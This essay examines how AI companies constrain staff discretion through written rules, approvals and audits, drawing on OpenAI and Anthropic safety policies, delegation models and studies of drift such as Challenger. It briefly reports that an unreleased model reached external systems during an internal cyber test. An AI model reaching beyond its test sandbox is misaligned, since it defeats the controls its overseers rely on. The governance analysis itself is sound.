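# How written rules limit the discretion of staff at AI companies

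## What AI companies leave to the judgment of staff and contractors

A chatbot's behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the company writes and the language model receives at the start of every conversation. As part of routine work, an engineer might rewrite a sentence about how the chatbot should handle questions on an election, try a few sample questions and put the new version live, where it soon applies to every user. A manager may have authorised the change, or the software may not have required approval. The company may or may not limit what she can write. If the new sentence has a bad effect that her sample questions missed, a colleague or a journalist might notice it first, as happened at xAI in 2025, when the company blamed unapproved prompt edits for the output of its chatbot Grok.

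AI companies leave many decisions to employees and contractors. Some are more consequential than editing a prompt, such as how to set up a test of a dangerous capability, whether a model is safe to release, and what to tell an outside evaluator. Companies limit this authority with written rules, approvals, audits and sanctions.

A person has discretion when the effective limits on their authority leave them free to choose among courses of action. This definition adapts one from the American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, whose *Discretionary Justice* (1969) examined how police officers, prosecutors and other officials use their powers. Davis chose the word "effective" because officials often do things that the law does not permit and nobody stops them. If a company forbids engineers to change the prompt on their own but its software lets them, the ban reduces their formal authority but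 not their discretion. Choosing not to act is also a use of discretion, as when an engineer sees a harmful instruction and leaves it in place.

Delegation means giving another person authority to decide on one's behalf while remaining answerable for the result. The product manager who lets engineers edit the prompt still answers for what the chatbot does. An operator, here, is a person or contractor who runs a system or test under the company's authority. (Some AI companies use the same word for business customers who build on their models.)

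A rule is a written instruction that specifies in advance what someone must do in given circumstances, such as "two people must approve every change to the live prompt". A standard names an aim or quality, such as "reasonable care", and leaves its application to judgment. An exception is recorded permission not to follow a rule in a particular case, given by someone with the authority to do so. A departure is conduct that breaks a stated norm without a valid exception. Suppose an engineer changes the live prompt alone because the chatbot is giving out dangerous advice. If a duty manager with the power to waive the second approval logs a waiver, the engineer is acting under an exception. Without that waiver, the same edit is a departure, even if the engineer had good reasons.

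### Why delegation is hard to supervise

Economists call the person who delegates work the "principal" and the person who does it the "agent" (here, a human). The principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more about the work than the principal and wants something at least slightly different. The engineer knows which wordings she tried, which sample questions went badly and how long she spent checking, while her manager sees only the finished sentence. The manager wants a reliable chatbot. The engineer probably does too, but she may also want to meet a deadline, avoid an awkward conversation about an earlier mistake, or move the chatbot's answers towards her own politics.

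The problem shrinks if either condition is missing, because a manager who could see everything would catch self-serving choices, and an engineer who wanted exactly what the company wanted would make only honest mistakes. But companies delegate largely because the agent knows more, and that same expertise makes the agent hard to supervise. Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the resulting cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on giving assurances, and the loss that remains because some decisions still go against the principal's interests. On this account, a company should expect some loss to remain, since past a certain point more monitoring costs more than it saves.

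Tests of AI models are hard to supervise. A low score on a test of dangerous skills can mean that the model lacks the skills or that the tester did not try very hard to bring them out, and a manager who sees only the score cannot tell which. Supervision gets harder with each layer of delegation, as when a board relies on a chief executive, who relies on a safety team, which relies on a contractor with its own deadlines and a client to please.

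### Who decides, and who can overrule

Much of the public evidence about who makes which decisions at AI companies comes from safety frameworks, the policies that describe how developers test for and limit severe risks from their models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, and every policy included some provision on accountability. Because these policies concern catastrophes such as biological attacks, they cover model releases in detail and daily operations much less fully.

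**Prompts and training settings.** The team that owns a prompt or a training run usually makes these choices, and its managers can reverse them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires a formal change process for models of "High" capability, meaning models that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm. OpenAI must authorise, document, test and approve every modification to systems, applications and infrastructure before it takes effect, and changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver. OpenAI does not specify whether this process covers system prompts, or which office would approve changes to them. It has since removed at least one training choice from researchers, as *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now holds that it should train frontier models with no live internet access.

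Staff who run an evaluation choose the questions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the barriers between the model and the outside world. OpenAI narrows these choices by asking for the strongest available settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the result comes close to what a determined attacker could extract. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, can demand deeper tests. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, which METR reproduces, a designated member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment even when the written triggers for one had not occurred.

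These powers help only if someone above the tester learns that a test was weak. Anthropic (2026) reports that when it reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low. The barriers around a test matter as much as its difficulty. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes OpenAI tightening network access and permissions across its research systems after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test.

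OpenAI relies on staff to judge whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. Staff decide in advance which scores on automated tests would suggest a dangerous capability, then compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold or that it has not, or ask for more research. The scores inform this decision but don't settle it, because OpenAI also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, adds that some tests can rule a capability out but cannot establish that a model has it. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not show otherwise.

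In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It acknowledged that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model so that it would not rely on those assessments alone.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on releases, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates decides. OpenAI states that its leadership can act without the group's participation and that the group has no power to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. The company's November 2026 account describes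 a safety review before employees can use a model outside research, and another before its public release. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which leaves open which ones the group sees.

Anthropic's 2025 policy left these decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company rewrote the policy around periodic risk reports in February 2026, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a report when the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning how much danger the model adds to what already exists. The trust is a body of outside trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic notes that since April 2026 the trust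 can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the company's choice of reviewer.

**Dangerous users.** Software blocks some requests and passes others to human reviewers, who may restrict or ban an account. OpenAI lists permanent bans and channels to law enforcement among its possible safeguards. It presents the list as illustrative and does not specify who may impose a ban, who hears objections, or who decides that a conversation is alarming enough to report to the police. For wider safety incidents, OpenAI has a response plan with procedures for judging severity and notifying internal teams.

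A manager or system owner typically grants access to internal data, and security staff can withdraw it. OpenAI bases access on job function and need to know, and requires regular audits of who has it. For access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, OpenAI calls for detailed logs and approval by several people. It screens contractors as well as employees. Anthropic's plans of October 2024 called for temporary access to weights, with only the permissions needed, after a written justification and a colleague's approval.

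**Disclosure to outsiders.** Companies decide what to publish about their tests and may redact it. Employees who talk to an evaluator decide how much to volunteer. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors for a pilot of embedded evaluation, in which assessors work inside the developer with access to its staff and systems. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms announced by one of the four, Apollo Research. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The company therefore keeps considerable control over whether the public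 learns what employees tell the evaluator. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

Companies thus publish the most detail about decisions made by the chief executive and the least about those made by reviewers or engineers. Internal manuals may fill the gap, but outsiders have few ways to check. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, found little evidence that existing outside assurance covered developers' organisational controls or their compliance with their own frameworks.

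### Davis's three remedies

Davis argued that even under a government of laws, officials need discretion to fit decisions to individual cases. He thought the sensible aim was to remove the discretion that serves no purpose and control the rest. He proposed to confine, structure and check discretion.

Confining discretion means using rules to limit the choices staff can make. For example, the company might forbid the engineer from making any prompt edit that names a living politician. Davis urged agencies to write such rules early, starting with narrow rules or even hypothetical cases when they did not yet know how to write a general rule.

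Structuring governs how a person decides within the limits of their discretion. Davis favoured doing this openly, through published policies, stated findings, written reasons and precedents that later decision-makers can consult. An engineer is still free to change a sentence when she must record her reasons in a log that her colleagues read, but she will probably think harder first. The log also lets the next engineer see whether similar edits received similar treatment.

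Checking means that a second person reviews the decision and can correct it. In government, that person may be a superior, an ombudsman or a judge. When someone edits the prompt, the reviewer may be a colleague who must approve the edit or an auditor who samples last month's changes.

OpenAI's procedure for releasing a model confines, structures and checks discretion to some degree. Test scores fixed in advance confine the judgment about capability, but only loosely, because the Safety Advisory Group may weigh other evidence. The reports and the group's recorded reasoning structure the decision, and employees may ask for a summary of them. The checking is weaker than it looks on the organisation chart. The chief executive appoints the Safety Advisory Group and may bypass it, so it can give him reasons but cannot correct him. Only the board can do that, and its information comes largely from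 the people whose decisions it reviews. Gomez and colleagues propose an internal audit function that reports directly to the board and examines areas including release gates, escalation and the power to override controls.

Davis was also writing about public officials, whose decisions courts can review and citizens can sometimes force them to explain. An engineer at a private company owes that explanation to her employer. Employers now have a few legal duties of their own. For example, the California statute that METR excerpts requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

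### Poor judgment, breach and change of the rule

An engineer who follows every procedure and writes a foolish sentence has shown poor judgment within her authority. If she skips the second approval she has breached a rule, even if the sentence is excellent. And if the company abolishes the second approval through its proper procedure, the engineer who edits alone the next day has done nothing wrong, though the new rule may be unwise. (A "lawful" change, in this sense, is one that follows the organisation's own procedure for amendment.)

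Critics and companies often fail to distinguish between poor judgment, a breach of the rules and a bad amendment to them, which need different remedies. If someone used poor judgment, the company can provide training, clarify its standards or give the job to someone else. If someone broke a rule, the company needs to consider sanctions and find out why its controls didn't prevent the breach. If an amendment is bad, its critics need to argue with whoever approved it.

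In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and listed four matters in which it had fallen short of the policy's letter. It had completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, which was a small breach, and it said the delay had produced better tests. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months. This rule change made future evaluations at four or five months compliant, but the earlier round remained a breach.

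Staff had also replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy with others that they considered stronger. This may well have been good judgment, but on one reading of an ambiguous passage, they needed to amend the policy first. The weak test techniques look more like poor judgment without a breach, since staff ran the evaluations but left out methods that a careful tester would have used. Yet Anthropic put this on the same list as the missed deadline. When a policy asks for thorough testing without specifying the techniques, a poor choice of technique can count as bad judgment or as non-compliance, depending on how strictly the reader interprets the standard.

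Whether a change to a company's rules is lawful depends on who made it and how. OpenAI specifies who may propose updates to its Frontier Governance Framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. The legal department oversees the process, and material changes go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary. The company has committed to publishing the changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. Anthropic publishes dated versions, most with the changes marked. These records let outsiders compare a company's conduct with the rules in force at the time.

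Written rules also make it possible to see when a company has loosened one. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote so that one of its security standards no longer covered the threat from sophisticated insiders. The earlier wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. An employee who followed the new text did not break the rule, even if a reader thinks the change was a mistake.

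OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own safeguard requirements in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and share information to support that claim.

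## How much latitude to give: a model and the field experiments

A company that delegates to better-informed staff must decide how much freedom to give them. Economists study this decision with a model that goes back to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work, and school algebra is enough to solve its simplest version.

Suppose the engineer who edits the chatbot's prompt also controls how readily it answers medical questions. She does this with a numerical dial. Low settings make the chatbot refuse more often, and high settings make it answer more often. The right setting depends on how well a new model handles such questions, which she has learned from trial runs. The company knows only that the right setting lies between 0 and 1 and that every value in that range is equally likely. (The dial itself goes higher than 1.)

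The company's loss from a wrong setting is the square of the error, so missing by 0.2 gives a loss of 0.04, four times the loss from missing by 0.1. The loss is the same whether the chatbot is too strict or too permissive. The engineer's loss follows the same formula, but she measures errors from her own preferred setting, which is always higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b. Perhaps she receives the complaints about refusals while another team receives those about bad advice. Economists call b her bias, though it need not involve any dishonesty. The company cannot use bonuses to correct this bias and can only choose which settings she may use.

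At one extreme, the company could fix the dial at 1/2 and ignore what she knows, which gives an average squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. At the other, it could let her choose freely, but she would always set the dial too high by b, which gives a squared error of b². Full discretion is therefore better than a fixed dial when b is below about 0.29 (the square root of 1/12) and worse when b is above it.

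The company can improve on both by forbidding settings above some cap, c, and leaving her free below it. The best cap depends only on the cases in which it changes what she does. She wants the right setting plus b, so the cap stops her whenever the right setting is above c − b, and she then picks c. The company cannot tell these cases apart, so it wants c to be the best single setting for all of them, which is the midpoint of their right settings. Those run from c − b up to 1, so the midpoint is (c − b + 1)/2. Setting this equal to c gives c = 1 − b. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give the same condition for a wider class of cases: the cap should be the action the company would choose if it knew only that the cap would stop her.

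The loss under this cap has two parts. When the right setting is below 1 − 2b, the engineer gets the setting she wants, which is too high by b, so the loss is b². In the remaining cases, a share 2b of the total, the right settings are spread evenly over a stretch of length 2b with the cap in the middle, so the average squared error is (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Weighting the two parts gives (1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) uses the same formula. The formula holds until b reaches 1/2, where the cap is also 1/2. From there on, the engineer always wants more than the cap allows, so the company has in effect fixed the dial.

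| Bias b | Loss, dial fixed at 1/2 | Loss, full discretion | Best cap | Loss with the cap | Cases in which she gets her way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 40% |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.1, nearly all the gain over a fixed dial comes from letting the engineer choose, and the cap adds little. At 0.3, an employer who compared only full trust with no trust would fix the dial, but a cap at 0.7 cuts the loss by about a third compared with fixing it. By 0.4, the employer can gain hardly anything from the engineer's knowledge.

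Other kinds of restriction do worse in this setting. A floor would push the engineer upwards when she already goes too high. A gap in the middle of the dial, such as a ban on everything between 0.4 and 0.6, would send her to whichever edge was nearer to what she wanted. She would end up lower about as often as higher, so she would still overshoot by b on average, and her choices would vary more. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, note that Holmström compared only unbroken ranges of permitted actions. They credit Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, with finding the best rule of any kind for the uniform case. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, extended the analysis well beyond that case and showed that an unbroken range remains best when the two sides' preferences are close enough.

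The uniform assumption matters, though, because if strict settings are right much more often than permissive ones, the company may do best to fix the dial even when it could enforce a cap. A cap lets the company use the engineer's information about the high cases, but it also lets her overshoot in the low ones. When high cases are rare, the frequent overshooting can outweigh the occasional benefit. Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, changed a different assumption by allowing only a few possible states, equally likely and evenly spaced. The agent then never gets her favourite action. Unless her bias is so large that a single action is best, the best list of permitted actions has gaps that push her towards a compromise with the principal. Many decisions at an AI company are probably more like this than like setting a dial, since a test may come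 back only as passed, failed or unclear.

### Unknown bias, weak enforcement and disasters

A company needs to know b to use the formula, and employees have little reason to reveal it. If the company believes the engineer's bias is 0.1 and sets the cap at 0.9, but her bias is really 0.4, its loss is 0.102, which is worse than with the fixed dial. If it instead sets a cap of 0.6 for someone whose bias is only 0.1, it loses 0.027, about three times the loss under the correct cap but still far less than with the fixed dial. In this example, it is safer to overestimate the bias than to underestimate it.

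More general models give similar results. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a principal who knows only the largest bias the agent might have and wants protection against the worst case. The best rule is the one designed for that largest bias. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that when the principal's losses grow steeply enough, one cap for everybody is best, even though a menu of terms would let the more trustworthy employees choose looser limits. In *Random Cap* (2026), the principal also does not know how likely the different states are. Drawing the cap at random and then announcing it beats any cap chosen in advance, because it hedges against the distribution for which a given cap works badly. A company seems unlikely to set its testers' limits by lottery, but the result shows how much the simple cap relies on the company knowing how likely the different states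 are.

The model also assumes that the engineer obeys the cap. At a bias of 0.4, a cap improves on a fixed dial by less than 0.009, while ignoring the cap leaves the company 0.085 worse off. If the company can lock the dial in software but can only ask her to respect a cap, it should lock the dial once she disregards the cap more than about one time in ten. At a bias of 0.1, by the same calculation, the company does better to trust her, because even with no cap she does far less damage than a fixed dial.

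The company must also let the engineer's choice stand. If she picks 0.5 under a cap of 0.9, and the company knows that her bias is 0.1, it can work out that the right setting is 0.4 and will be tempted to lower hers to match. An engineer who expects this will pick 0.6 the next time, and the company will no longer be able to infer the right setting reliably from her choices. Alonso and Matouschek's 2004 paper shows that a cap works only if the principal can resist such corrections, for example because it values its reputation with future staff. A principal with too little restraint can do no better than offer a short list of options.

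Squared losses describe disasters poorly. With a bias of 0.1 and the best cap, the engineer overshoots by 0.1 in 80% of cases, and each of these counts as a small, tolerable loss in the model. Suppose instead that every overshoot of 0.1 or more also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm. If the harm adds a loss of 100 on the same scale, the expected loss under the cap rises to 0.089. Delegation is still better than fixing the dial at 1/2, which also overshoots in many cases and now has an expected loss of 0.123. If the harm adds 1,000, the expected loss under the cap is about 0.81, and the company would do much better fixing the dial at 0, where it never overshoots and the expected loss is 0.33. The right amount of discretion therefore depends on the size of a harm that the company may never have seen, and in this example a tenfold error in estimating that size reverses the answer.

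The model also leaves out the work of finding the right setting, which is a reason to allow more freedom. The engineer in the model already knows the setting, whereas a real one has to run trials. Ball and Gao study an agent who must work to learn the state and who works harder when the knowledge will let him get more of what he wants. A principal can encourage this work by forbidding the action the agent would choose if he had learned nothing. The company might forbid the engineer to leave the dial where it was for the previous AI model, so that she cannot skip the trials and keep the old setting. But then she cannot keep it even when her trials show that it is right. If the agent's bias is small, the best rule includes such a gap in the permitted range, although in the basic model a gap only does harm.

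### Formal and real authority

A company that distrusts its engineer might prefer to keep the decision and ask her for a recommendation. In the model, this does worse than a cap whenever her bias, b, is between 0 and 1/2. With a bias of 0.1, she would add 0.1 to every figure if the company believed her reports, and more if it discounted them. By the formulas in Jain and Roy, she can credibly convey only whether the right setting is above or below 0.3. The company then chooses 0.65 or 0.15, the middle of the range she has indicated. (When the right setting is exactly 0.3, she wants 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she gains nothing by lying.) The average loss is 0.031, more than three times the loss under the cap. Once her bias passes 1/4, the company can learn nothing from her advice.

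Companies often keep the right to decide but follow a subordinate's recommendation anyway. Aghion and Tirole (1997) explain why in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. For each of them, at least one project would be very bad. If the boss learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she prefers. If she learns nothing, choosing for herself is too risky, so she approves the subordinate's proposal, provided that their interests overlap enough to make it better than doing nothing.

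Suppose the boss has formal authority over every decision, and she becomes informed 20% of the time and the subordinate 80% of the time, independently of each other. The boss then makes the choice herself in only 20% of cases, the subordinate's proposal goes through in 64%, and in the other 16% neither knows enough to act.

A release committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, is in the boss's position when its only information is a report by the team that ran the tests. Such a committee's approval rate is poor evidence of its real authority. If it approves everything, the proposals may all be excellent, the committee may be unable to recognise a bad one, or a few past refusals may have taught staff not to propose what it would reject.

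Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates even when the formal rules stay the same. A boss with too many files has little time for each, and an urgent decision leaves her no time to investigate. Dividing the power to intervene among several superiors has a similar effect, because each of them gains less from investigating. Release decisions at AI companies often involve a full agenda and a deadline, so the theory would predict that superiors often approve what staff propose without investigating it themselves.

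Some ratification may be worth having. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so closer supervision can leave both of them less informed. He also has less reason to share what he knows. If their interests differ enough, anything he tells her that helps her investigate also helps her overrule him. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate in this position communicates more when he has the formal right to decide.

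They contrast this with ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance which action is wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer supervision improves behaviour. Both situations arise at an AI company. Checking more often whether anyone has edited the live prompt without approval should only help, because everyone knows what counts as a breach. Having a committee redo a tester's judgment about how hard to push a model is riskier, since the tester may push less hard and leave the problem to the committee.

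A committee can use its veto well even when it is uninformed. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who knows that one of the possible projects would harm her but not which one. If the subordinate has evidence she can verify, she can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. A release committee could likewise refuse to discuss a model until it had test logs ruling out a named danger. A low test score alone would not be enough, because the committee must be able to check the evidence.

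Another arrangement lets staff act without permission and lets the boss stop them afterwards, though doing so is burdensome. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. The boss steps in only when she finds that the loss is large, so staff keep most of their initiative. This arrangement works for decisions the company can reverse. An engineer can restore last week's prompt in minutes, although this does not undo what the chatbot told people in the meantime. If the company has published a model's weights, stepping in later achieves very little.

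### What happened when organisations changed the limits

Government procurement officers in Punjab, Pakistan, buy supplies for public offices, and a monitor has to approve their purchases. In *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2020) report an experiment with 600 of these officers in 26 districts. They shifted some of the monitors' authority to one group of officers, offered a second group performance pay, gave a third group both, and left the rest as they were. Autonomy alone lowered the prices officers paid by 9%, with no drop in quality. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Performance pay had little effect except where the monitor did not cause delays. Time records show that officers with more autonomy spent more time on procurement, but the extra time lowered prices only where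 monitors had been causing delays.

The monitors in Punjab also had discretion, and some used it badly, so the experiment compared one person's discretion with another's. VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the study, argues that checking purchases in advance probably does more harm than good in many places, and recommends more freedom combined with rigorous audits afterwards. The results support the claim about advance checks fairly directly. The recommendation is reasonable, but the gains in the experiment came from loosening approvals, so they cannot show how much tougher audits would add.

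In Gujarat, India, a pollution regulator had discretion over which plants to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits it chose itself.

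Those plants received both more inspections and less targeting, so the raw comparison cannot separate the two effects. Duflo and colleagues used the experimental data to fit a model of how the regulator chooses which plants to inspect. They estimate that half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the plants that the regulator expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure is less certain than the experimental result because it depends on the model being roughly right. In a working-paper version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) estimate that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the control group, again because random visits were less likely to reach the worst polluters. The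 regulator targeted inspections this effectively despite having poor information about which plants were polluting, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions further.

Discretion did much worse in hiring. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers at different times in different locations. The test graded each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could override it. Workers hired after a location adopted the test stayed about 15% longer. Among managers with similar pools of applicants, those who overrode the test more often hired workers who quit sooner. The researchers judged it unlikely that these managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for better work, based on output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

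The hiring managers' discretion was not randomly assigned, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. Managers who often override the test may work in places where good staff are hard to keep, and controlling for the applicant pool may not fully remove that difference. The study suggests that bad exceptions outweighed good ones among the managers who made the most exceptions, but it does not imply that every exception was a mistake.

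The delegation model allows for a biased manager but assumes that the manager always knows the right answer. Mistakes can do as much harm as bias. If the engineer in the dial example has no bias but typically misreads her trials by 0.3, and trusts her readings anyway, the company loses 0.09 on average, more than if it had fixed the dial and ignored her. A cap is a poor remedy because she errs in both directions.

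These studies differ on the value of discretion largely because they compared it with different things. In Punjab the alternative was a slow monitor, in Gujarat it was a lottery, and in the 15 firms it was a test that predicted how long people would stay. Even a poorly informed regulator can easily outperform a lottery, but a manager has to know quite a lot, and use it well, to outperform a good test. A company deciding whether to let staff override an automated safety test should therefore ask how well that test predicts the harm. The hiring study supports strict limits on overrides when the test has a good record. A new test has no such record if it measures a capability that no earlier model had, and staff who distrust its score may well be right.

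### Rare and severe harms

Researchers could measure the effects of discretion in purchasing and hiring because prices and job tenure are easy to observe, and a bad purchase or a bad hire does limited damage. But suppose that giving testers more latitude tripled the chance of a severe incident, from one in 10,000 decisions to three in 10,000. An experiment with 1,000 decisions in each group would have about a two-in-three chance of recording no incidents in either group. The researchers might then accurately report that latitude had saved time without measurable harm.

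Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Average prices could fall 9% even if a few officers made terrible purchases, which a provincial government can absorb. An AI company might save a lot of time by letting testers choose their own network settings, but lose far more if a model once reached outside systems. The Punjab result is therefore good evidence for relaxing approvals on routine, reversible work such as minor prompt edits, but weak evidence about letting one person decide whether a dangerous-capability test may have internet access.

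The Gujarat study comes closest to the problem of severe harm, because a small number of extreme polluters accounted for much of what the regulator was looking for. Discretion helped there, but the regulator's staff used it to choose where to look, not to decide whether the emission limits applied to a plant. A safety team could likewise be free to choose which models, teams or logs to examine closely without being given the power to waive a limit.

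The cap in the delegation model is similarly one-sided, since the engineer may always go lower without asking. Applied to safety, this would let staff be stricter than the written policy on their own authority but require them to get permission to be more lenient. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had the power to order extra assessments.

One-sided limits work only if the company has guessed correctly whether its staff will tend to be too lenient or too strict. Commercial pressure usually encourages staff to release sooner and test less, so a limit on leniency is a sensible default. But it would not stop an engineer from making the chatbot refuse questions about a politician she admired, because that change would formally count as making it stricter.

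## How permitted latitude turns into departure from the rules

A team that gets permission to shorten a safety test once will probably find it easier to shorten the next one. After a few releases the short test is normal, and nobody remembers deciding to adopt it. This gradual movement of normal practice away from the written rule is called drift. It can end in a departure from the rules, but the best-known study of drift is about a disaster in which, according to the study's author, people followed the rules.

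### Challenger and the moving baseline

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart just over a minute after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had advised against launching in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. After a presidential commission reported on the accident, news stories focused on managers who had supposedly violated NASA's rules.

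The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015) examined those supposed violations in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996. *Risk in the rules*, a Times Higher Education interview with her, describes how she worked back from the eve of the launch, reconstructing earlier decisions from documents and archives. She studied the three most controversial cases in depth and concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she recalls that the commission treated NASA's "waivers" as recklessly setting requirements aside, although a waiver resulted from a formal process.

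NASA's engineers had not expected the O-rings to suffer any damage in flight. When they found some, they acknowledged a risk, reviewed the evidence, concluded that the joint would still seal, and formally accepted the risk. The shuttle flew again and returned, and the next time they found damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of their original expectation of none. Vaughan traces this cycle through the flights of 1981 to 1985 and calls it the normalization of deviance. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers' repeated repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning, so NASA came to see the problem as acceptable. When engineers worried about the cold, they did not have enough data to persuade the managers.

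Columbia Magazine describes the normalization of deviance as a process in which departures from norms, here safety protocols, become ingrained. But if Vaughan's finding is right, each waiver was a valid exception, so NASA drifted a long way without a single departure in the sense used here. That is a problem for anyone who relies on written rules, because an auditor who checked only whether people had permission would have found nothing wrong.

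The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they must have seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. Even if every flight had carried a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would have been more than a third.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which a player who survives one shot takes the next more lightly. Vaughan rejects the comparison because engineering analysis supported the decisions, but in both accounts people at NASA took past success as evidence of safety.

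Vaughan had unusually good evidence for a study of decisions inside an organisation because so much of the paperwork was available. But she studied a single case, chosen because it ended in disaster. Researchers rarely study organisations this way when they accept odd results and no disaster follows, so the case cannot establish how often normalization leads to harm. In the preface to the later edition, she discusses the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 after a similar process. This makes it less likely that Challenger was a freak event, though the same agency was responsible for both.

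### Local habits and rules that everyone ignores

In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, while the crew of an American radar plane monitored the area. Scott Snook, an army officer, studied the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and found that each group had adapted the written procedures to its own daily work. The helicopters transmitted a different identification code from the one the fighters checked for. They also routinely entered the zone before the fighters had swept it, although the fighter pilots believed no friendly aircraft could be there yet.

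Snook called this practical drift. The adaptations made sense within each group, and on most days they did no harm because the groups had little to do with one another. But each group assumed that the others still followed the written procedures, and that assumption failed on the day they needed to coordinate closely. Something similar could happen at an AI company. The evaluation team might loosen a test's network restrictions because it expects the infrastructure team to block outside traffic, while the infrastructure team leaves a gap because it believes that evaluators run only sealed tests.

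Snook relied heavily on the military investigation's detailed records. Like Vaughan, he studied one disaster after the fact. An investigator who knows the outcome can easily pick out the adaptations that contributed to it, but will find it harder to notice the many that were useful.

Alvin Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954) is a study of an ordinary workplace, a gypsum mine and factory in the United States, based on interviews and observations by Gouldner and his students. The factory had a no-smoking rule, which mattered mainly to the company that insured it against fire. Workers smoked and managers let them, except when an inspector was due. Gouldner called this "mock bureaucracy". Workers and managers took other safety rules much more seriously, because they thought those rules prevented accidents.

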